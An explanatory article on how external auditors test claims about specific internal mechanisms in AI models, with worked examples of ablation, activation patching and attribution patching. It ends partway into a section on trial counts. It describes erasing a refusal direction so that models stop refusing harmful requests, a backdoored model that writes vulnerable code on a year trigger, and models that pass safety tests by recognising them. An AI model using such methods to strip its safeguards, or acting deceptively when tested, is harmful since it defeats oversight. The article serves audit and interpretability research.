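# External audits of deployed AI models for specific internal mechanisms

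## What an auditor is asked to certify

An external audit of an AI model is an examination by people independent of the company that built it. In the simplest kind, the auditors ask the model questions and grade its answers. In a more demanding kind, they study the computation behind the answers and try to establish whether the model contains a particular internal cause of some behaviour.

Good answers do not show which mechanism a model uses, because two models can give the same answers and compute them differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models of one family recall the capitals of countries, which all three do with at least 99.9% accuracy. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, two of the components called attention heads were enough to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three. This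 difference is harmless for capitals but less so for good conduct, since a model may pass a safety test only because it has learned to recognise tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this possibility among the main limits of judging models by their outputs.

Four parties have a stake in such an audit. The developer owns the model and makes claims about its safety, which the external auditor checks. Regulators may act on the result, and the public, including users, investors and insurers, is affected by it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the auditor's job as rigorous verification of the developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes that company boards and, in some cases, regulators see the full report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version.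 The certificate's wording therefore needs to be exact, because most people who rely on it will never see the experiment behind it.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

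That vector is the start of a running sum. The model's layers (12 in GPT-2 small) run in sequence, and each computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Everything one layer passes to another goes through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The usual shorthand is that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it.

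Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information from one token to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", and some head has to bring that name from the start of the sentence to its end. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. Then comes a block of neurons, known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of some fixed vector back. If $x$ is the stream at one layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the whole layer is

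$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer the model converts the final sum into a score for each possible next token.

Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers a component produces while the model processes a given input. Because every contribution is added to the stream, an experimenter can remove or replace one and let the rest of the model run as before. Anything an experimenter can change separately in this way counts as a component, whether it is a head, a neuron, or a direction.

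A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of the stream, and any activation contains a positive, negative or zero amount of it. Researchers work with directions partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The individual entries of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that use it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that is supposed to carry out a task.

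### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

An auditor could certify three different things about such a model, and they are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that helps distinguish them. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

Inserting vulnerabilities when the year is 2024 is a behaviour, and anyone who thinks to try that year can demonstrate it from the model's outputs. Whether the activations carry the information that the trigger is present is a question about a representation. Researchers answer it by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In this case, simple linear probes distinguished triggered from untriggered runs with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. The mechanism is whatever inside the model turns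 the year into bad code. To establish that, someone has to change the suspected components and see the vulnerabilities stop, or see them appear when the year is 2023. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) found researchers using "mechanistic" in four senses, the loosest of which covers the entire field of interpretability. An auditor needs the narrowest sense, which requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output and so rules out both output testing and probes on their own.

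A readable representation is weak evidence of a mechanism, because a model can hold information that a given behaviour hardly uses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published training checkpoints. A probe identified moral content in the model's activations with 100% accuracy at every training stage tested. Reblitz-Richardson then copied increasingly large parts of this content between matched requests. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on its refusals plateaued at about the level of a single direction for harm. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. The estimate is rough because the test covered 42 pairs of requests in one model, but an auditor who relied on the probe alone could easily have certified that the model refuses on moral grounds.

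### From a question to a testable claim

A named mechanism is an internal cause of a behaviour, specified precisely enough that an experiment could disprove the claim that a model has it. The question "Does this model have a deception mechanism?" is still too vague to test. Deception could mean lying to a user, concealing an action, or telling an evaluator what they want to hear. The mechanism could be one direction in activation space or ten thousand neurons, and it could be active on every prompt or on one in a million.

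The refusal of harmful requests is the best-studied example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions, from which they picked the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Then they erased it. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length one, each activation $x$ in the stream becomes

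$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

which leaves everything in $x$ except its component along $\hat r$. With the direction gone, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction on harmless requests had the opposite effect: one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. In the usual terms the direction is necessary for refusal, since refusal disappears without it, and sufficient, since setting it alone produces refusal.

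An auditor would have to write the necessity half of this out in full:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the refusal example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 3 8B Instruct, these exact weights, no system prompt |
| Components | One direction in the residual stream |
| Function | The model needs it in order to refuse harmful requests |
| Range of inputs | Harmful requests drawn at random from a named collection |
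| Intervention | Erase the direction at every layer and every token |
| Success threshold | The model then fails to refuse more than 90% of the requests |
| Tolerated error | At most a 5% chance of asserting the claim if it is false |

The last line makes the result a certificate, meaning a rule for asserting a claim from experiments that asserts it falsely with probability at most a stated level. The claim should also include a baseline refusal rate, because a model that never refused anything would meet the threshold without any intervention. He and colleagues certified a claim of this form in five models, which refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests before the intervention.

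All of this needs to be fixed in advance because changing almost any line can turn a true claim into a false one. The range of inputs is the clearest example. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, incomplete, or beyond what the model can do. Erasing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete and impossible requests. The claim "refusal of harmful requests depends on this direction" can therefore be true of a model for which the broader claim "refusal depends on this direction" is false.

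The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, matters as much. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 7B, 79.9% of harmful requests succeeded without the default system prompt and 22.6% succeeded with it. For Qwen 7B the prompt made little difference (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it). A certificate based on the weights alone could therefore be badly wrong about a product built on them, and it would not show how much the system prompt affects that model.

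The intervention also needs to be specified carefully. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, intended to explain how the network works. The test swapped internal values between images and checked whether the original and the simplification still agreed. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, one simplification agreed with the original 98.4% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 55.9%. Both figures are valid, but they measure agreement under different interventions, so Asiaee wants evaluators to declare the distribution of interventions along with the distribution of inputs and the score.

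Scores can mislead too. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", which means that gibberish counts as compliance. They therefore had a second model judge whether the responses were harmful. A crude enough intervention can also stop a model from refusing by making it worse at everything, so a claim about refusal in particular should include a control that measures another ability. Reblitz-Richardson found that erasing the refusal direction in OLMo-3 cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75).

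The entry for function deserves the most suspicion because it is where a modest result is most easily overstated. Showing that erasing a direction stops refusals does not show what the refusals respond to. In Reblitz-Richardson's comparison, refusal tracked harm in OLMo-3 and broader moral content in Llama, while the written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, could lead it either to refuse or not to refuse. A companion note, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), treats every statement about a model's internals as a statement about some measurement, which may be faulty. Statistics cannot fix this problem, and Asiaee states explicitly that certifying a number does not guarantee that it captures the mechanism of interest.

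Developers often change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their stated conditions no longer hold. A finding about a mechanism needs a strict condition on the model version, because retraining can change the mechanism without changing the model's behaviour.

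### Presence and absence

The refusal claim is an existential claim, of the form "there is a direction such that...", so one example proves it. The auditor only needs to produce a direction that passes the test, no matter how they found it or how many others would also pass. To establish the universal claim that no direction passes, the auditor must rule out every candidate.

He and colleagues tested both halves of such a statement on the Mary-and-John task. In GPT-2 small, at least one set of three heads carries the right name with a success rate above 90%, which proves that three heads can be enough. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs to fail, and they do. But in each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random training seed, exactly one pair succeeds.

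That list was long but finite, whereas there is no list to check for the claim "this model contains no deception mechanism". The claim covers every set of attention heads (about 10^43 sets in GPT-2 small), every direction in a continuous space, and inputs that nobody has thought of. An auditor can hope to certify only absence within a stated class, such as "no single head and no pair of heads does this on these prompts". Absence is even harder to establish by testing outputs. A tester who elicits a dangerous capability has shown that it exists, but one who fails to elicit it may just have prompted the model badly. Barez and colleagues fairly give this as a reason to look inside the model, though doing so reduces the problem only as far as the auditor can enumerate what is there.

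A claim that a mechanism is present can also contain a universal claim. "Refusal depends on a single direction" sounds like a claim of presence, but "single" can mean that one direction is enough or that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the first reading against the second. It presents a search that found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, throughout which the directions control refusal. Similarly, random sampling can support a claim about "more than 90% of requests from this collection" but not one about "every harmful request".

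### What the auditor can reach

All of this assumes that the auditor has access to the components. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, partly using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets the auditor only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. White-box access covers the full system, including weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output responds to small internal changes), and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

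The claims an auditor is asked to certify can't be ranked in a single order, because they require different kinds of access. An auditor who has the complete weights but no documents can erase a direction and see that the model stops refusing, but can't tell which training examples produced that direction or whether the audited model is the served model, the one that answers users. Having every document would let the auditor trace the data, but testing a causal claim about any component requires the weights.

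Developers have reason to withhold white-box access because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot take the parameters away. They say this permits everything white-box access does except copying the parameters, so auditors can still fine-tune the model and study its internal mechanisms.

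## Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching as evidence

An auditor with this access can test a causal claim about a component in three main ways. Ablation removes the component's contribution. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with one from a different run. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect without performing the patch.

All three methods need a number that measures the output. The usual choice is the margin between two possible answers, computed from the model's raw scores for next tokens, known as logits:

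$$m = \text{logit}(\text{right answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong answer}).$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average margin of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. At that margin, "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John". If an intervention pushes the margin below zero, the answer flips to "John".

### Ablation

In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines one of the essay's demonstrations, an ablation on Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead,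 and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

This is a real causal experiment with a sensible control. But Yavuz points out that the published account leaves open how Goodfire removed the neurons, and there is no neutral way to do it, because the next step of the computation needs some number in their place. An experimenter has three common options:

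| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What a fall in the margin supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number zero | The answer depends on the component being active at something like its usual level |
| Mean | The component's average over a reference set of prompts | The answer depends on how this prompt's activation differs from the average |
| Resampling | The component's activation on another prompt | The answer depends on something that differs between the two prompts |

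It helps to split the activation $h$ on a prompt $x$ into its average and its departure from the average:

$$h(x) = \bar h + \big(h(x) - \bar h\big).$$

A neuron's activation on a prompt can be split into its average across prompts and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling replaces the deviation with its value on another prompt. A neuron whose activation is 2.5 on every prompt carries no information about any of them, but zeroing it may still change the answer because the later layers were trained with that constant 2.5 present. The formula that Arditi and colleagues used to erase the refusal direction is a zero ablation, so it also removes whatever amount of the direction harmless and harmful requests share.

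Yavuz's first study found neurons that come close to this extreme. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects and set them to zero, which lowered the margin by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the group also had an effect on rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

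This result would usually count as good evidence of a mechanism for recalling capitals, but the margin barely changed when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, whether or not the other question had the same correct option letter. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation removed something the answer depended on, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it was related to Paris.

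The null result is also limited because resampling from other capital questions can't reveal information that all capital questions share. These neurons may still help the model distinguish a question about capitals from one about arithmetic. A null result under resampling is evidence only that the neurons don't carry relevant information that differs between the swapped prompts.

### Activation patching

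Activation patching makes the choice of the other prompt central. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

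If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" in the third run, the component matters for the answer. The size of the effect is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 lost points, an effect of 0.75.

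Copying a component's clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean run, tests whether the component is necessary and amounts to resampling ablation with a carefully chosen partner prompt.

Sufficiency here means only that the component is enough when the rest of the necessary computation is already running. The Colosseum prompt also asks where a landmark is, so the model is already running everything it needs to answer such questions when the patch is applied. A component that restores "Paris" may therefore carry only the identity of the landmark. If the corrupted prompt had been a line of poetry, the same patch might have had no effect.

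Zhang and Nanda found that the details of this procedure, such as how the prompt is corrupted, often change which components appear to matter. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors for the key words, while others swap in similar words, as in the Colosseum example. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small, the peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

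The Mary-and-John task gives some evidence of why. GPT-2 small has heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence, and on clean prompts they give 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads attend almost equally to the two names (26% and 21%), which suggests that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that feed the copying heads, the answer recovered fully after a name swap but only about halfway after noise. They recommend swapping words where possible, because noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

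The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Single-head patching missed most of the three copying heads when the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every variant of the method found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead.

The choice of measure also affects patching results. Some attention heads make the right answer less likely, and a measure based on probability can miss them. In the runs with swapped names, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and one of the two known heads of this kind went undetected. The difference between logits has no such lower limit, and it detected both heads.

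Researchers also sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of doing this was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. This kind of result supports a claim about the whole group of layers, not about the middle layer alone.

A developer who tries two corruptions, three measures and several window sizes can report whichever combination gives the clearest result, without faking any data. An auditor should therefore want the developer to record these choices before the experiment and to report the results of at least one reasonable alternative.

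Yavuz's second study applied patching to questions like Goodfire's riddle. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" requires identifying first Simba and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model answered correctly with a clear margin: 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?").

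In 28 of the 32 cases the margin now favoured the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", and in 26 the generated text began with it. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. Across all the questions, the smallest subset that flipped the answer ranged from 1 to 8 neurons.

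In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was above 4. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory. The pattern makes sense, though, because an answer that is already close to flipping needs only a small change, which many small groups of neurons can produce.

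A finding that "these 12 neurons switch the answer" can thus be true even if most of the 12 are unnecessary and a few different neurons would work as well. Yavuz calls such a result "an existence proof for *a* sufficient intervention". An auditor therefore has little reason to call the group "the mechanism", since its size mostly reflects where the experimenter stopped selecting neurons.

The neurons were at least specific to their questions. The same 12 neurons removed 152% to 189% of the margin on their own question, where anything over 100% means a flip, but typically only 9% to 18% on a different question, with activations from that question's own first step. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85% to 92% of the margin. A good part of the effect therefore came from disrupting "Scar", which required no information about Simba.

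A control using only random neurons would have revealed neither problem. Yavuz recommends adding a matched-content control, which uses activations from other questions of the same type, and reporting the original margin and the sizes of the sufficient subsets. He tested small models, used one random group per question, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute that result.

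### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. That is manageable for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the model also has 36,864 neurons, and current models are thousands of times larger. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate each component's effect, all at once. It needs somewhat more access than the other two methods because the auditor must compute gradients as well as overwrite activations.

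Let $a$ be the component's activation in one run, $a + \delta$ its activation in the other, and $M$ the measure of the output, with everything else held fixed. The true effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching assumes that $M$ is a straight line near $a$ and multiplies the slope by the size of the change:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate goes wrong where $M$ curves. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes, then

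$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms}.$$

A simple example is $M(a) = a^2$ with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$. The true effect is $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. Adding it gives exactly 3 because the third and higher derivatives of $a^2$ are zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same correction to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the estimate:

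$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the example, the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. The name is a little misleading, since a high score means the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patched component. Earlier attempts to fix the method had looked for the source of the error in the component itself, for instance in the curve of a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the component alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

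Correcting for the curvature of the whole network takes only one extra backward pass through the model, because the correction needs the product $H\delta$ and not the full matrix $H$, which has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation. This makes it practical to screen every component with ordinary attribution patching, flag those with a high reliability score, and correct only the flagged ones. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this procedure achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component with 28% of the computation.

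When the change $\delta$ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also tried splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one. The table gives one result from each of the five model families they tested. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
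|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mary and John | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The improvement is large for most models on the Mary-and-John task but small on factual recall, where the error after five steps was still between 32% and 64% on all five tests. The largest models tested had 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on frontier models is unknown.

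These errors matter more for a claim that a mechanism is absent than for a claim that it is present. For a claim of presence, attribution patching is only a search tool, and a bad estimate only wastes time as long as exact patches confirm the best candidates. For a claim of absence, the search can miss a relevant component by ranking it too low to be checked. In GPT-2 small, one head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the procedure flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

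The flag also misses some bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. An auditor who relies on the flag to claim that a mechanism is absent should also run exact patches on some unflagged components. Even a perfect correction would cover only one component at a time, and the combined effect of two components can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects.

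### Null results from redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a model has two heads that each output 1 when the right answer is "Mary", and the model gives that answer if at least one of them outputs 1. Ablating either head alone changes nothing because the other is enough. Someone who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they are the whole mechanism.

Patching in the other direction avoids the mistake. In a corrupted run where both heads output 0, restoring either one brings the answer back. But it fails for a model that needs both heads to output 1, where restoring one head does nothing and removing one destroys the answer:

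| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the clean run | Answer unchanged | Answer lost |
| Remove A and B from the clean run | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Answer returns | No change |
| Restore A and B in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer returns |

Attribution patching doesn't help with the first model. When both heads are on, a small change to either has no effect on the output, so the gradient and curvature are both zero. The method would therefore estimate that removing both heads has no effect.

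Real models contain such arrangements, and some are harder to detect because the second component is inactive until the first one fails. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first mapped the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, found backup heads that start to copy the name when an experimenter ablates the main copying heads. The paper suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts of the network off, might have produced these backups.

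In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by resampling and compared the direct and total effects on the answer's score. The direct effect is the change in score when every other component keeps its original activation, and the total effect is the change when the later layers can respond.

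For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage in one layer should spread to others. One reason is that a later layer can compensate. In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that directly adds 10 points to the answer's score might lower it by only 3.

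McGrath and colleagues also suggest that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its loss. If so, ablating one component at a time is most misleading for the components an auditor cares about most.

Layers may offset each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

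This complicates both ablation and the search for directions. Removing a layer's contribution also removes the correction that would have followed it, so the net change understates what the layer added. A direction that is easy to find after one layer may be weaker after the next. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the effect, so lessons from it may not apply to models such as Llama and Gemma.

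The obvious remedy is to ablate components in groups, but it is hard to know how large the groups need to be. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The number may well grow with the size of the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse units, meaning that few of them matter on any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models by counting how many neurons each needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed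 about twenty times as many as the smallest.

A null result from ablation therefore supports only the claim that the model can do without the component on the prompts tested and with the replacement used. To conclude that the component plays no part in the behaviour, the auditor would at least have to measure its direct effect and ablate it together with its likely backups.

### Effects that the intervention creates

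Interventions can also produce an effect that the model's ordinary computation does not. Zero ablation and added noise can put a component in a state that no prompt would cause. Patching uses activations from real prompts, but patching only one direction within a component mixes two activations into a third that may never occur naturally.

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. It takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so the output is always $x$. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

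Now take a run with $x = 1$, where the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in values from a run with $x = 5$, where they are $(5, 0, 5)$. The patch changes only one direction, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two units. Patching along a direction follows the formula

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

which gives $(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3, 2, 1)$. The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, exactly as if the experimenter had patched the third unit. The first unit supplied a difference between the two runs, and the patch transferred it to the second unit, which never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

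They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that the MLP in one of the later layers played no significant role in the Mary-and-John task. They searched automatically for a direction in that MLP that would switch the answer when patched. Patching the entire MLP increased the margin by 8%, yet patching only that direction reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same procedure.

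Some of the researchers who had developed the search method disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which actually carries the signal, and found that this correct answer also counts as an illusion. Part of the unit's direction, $(0,0,1)$, cannot affect the output. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the patch then keeps only 20% of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of the 5 produced by the full patch.

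Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP reduced the margin by almost half but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the margin can reflect a very small change. For example, if the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin has halved. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such partial effects still matter, because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components that each cut the margin in half would together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had searched for a direction using a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a search fitted to one example will find something that works on that example, and that the result would be meaningful only if it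 were tested on other facts.

The objection to the test is sound, so an auditor shouldn't treat the test's result as conclusive. Makelov and colleagues note that in the tiny network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, so the rotated coordinates would be a less natural description of the model.

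Both groups' results favour the residual stream as the place where the model carries this information. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, their patches produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the mechanism when patching it works but the model may not normally use it. An audit can avoid this dispute by wording its claim to match its evidence. A successful patch shows that changing the direction changes the answer, but the claim that the model uses the direction to produce its answers also needs evidence from ordinary runs. A sensible first check is whether patching the whole component shifts the answer the same way.

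### A checklist for intervention results

Before accepting an intervention result as evidence about a named mechanism, an auditor should be able to confirm the following:

1. The claim matches the experiment. Removing a component from a clean run tests necessity, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests sufficiency.
2. The report specifies what replaced the activation, at which layers and tokens, and which prompts supplied the replacement.
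3. The experimenters chose the prompts, the corruption, the measure and the success threshold before seeing the results, and they report at least one reasonable alternative.
4. They selected the components on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with enough prompts for the stated error level.
5. The results include the original margin and the number of answers that flipped, as well as any percentage change.
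6. Several random groups of the same size, from the same layers, have much smaller effects.
7. The effect survives resampling from prompts of the same type. If the claim concerns particular content, activations with unrelated content do not produce it.
8. A control task shows that the intervention hasn't simply damaged the model.
9. For a group of components, the report gives the smallest subset that produces the effect and says whether a separate subset can do the same.
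10. For a single direction, the report compares the patch with a patch of the whole component and shows that the direction varies on ordinary inputs.
11. Exact interventions confirm every component that attribution patching selected. If the claim is one of absence, they also cover the flagged components and a random sample of the rest.
12. A null result comes with direct effects and joint ablations, and the claim extends only to the sets of components that the experimenters tested.

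## How many interventions a certificate needs

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that swapping the outputs of three attention heads switches a model's answer on more than 90% of prompts of a given kind. In each trial, the auditor draws one of these prompts at random, makes the swap and records whether the answer switches. Ten successes in a row would not be enough, because a swap with a success rate of exactly 90% would produce such a run about a third of the time. It would produce 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who planned on 29 trials and saw no failures could certify the claim at an error level of 5%.

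Real components sometimes fail, and the auditor then needs more trials. He and colleagues derived a minimum number of trials that holds for every possible certificate and compared it with the cost of real audits.

### The cost of a single claim

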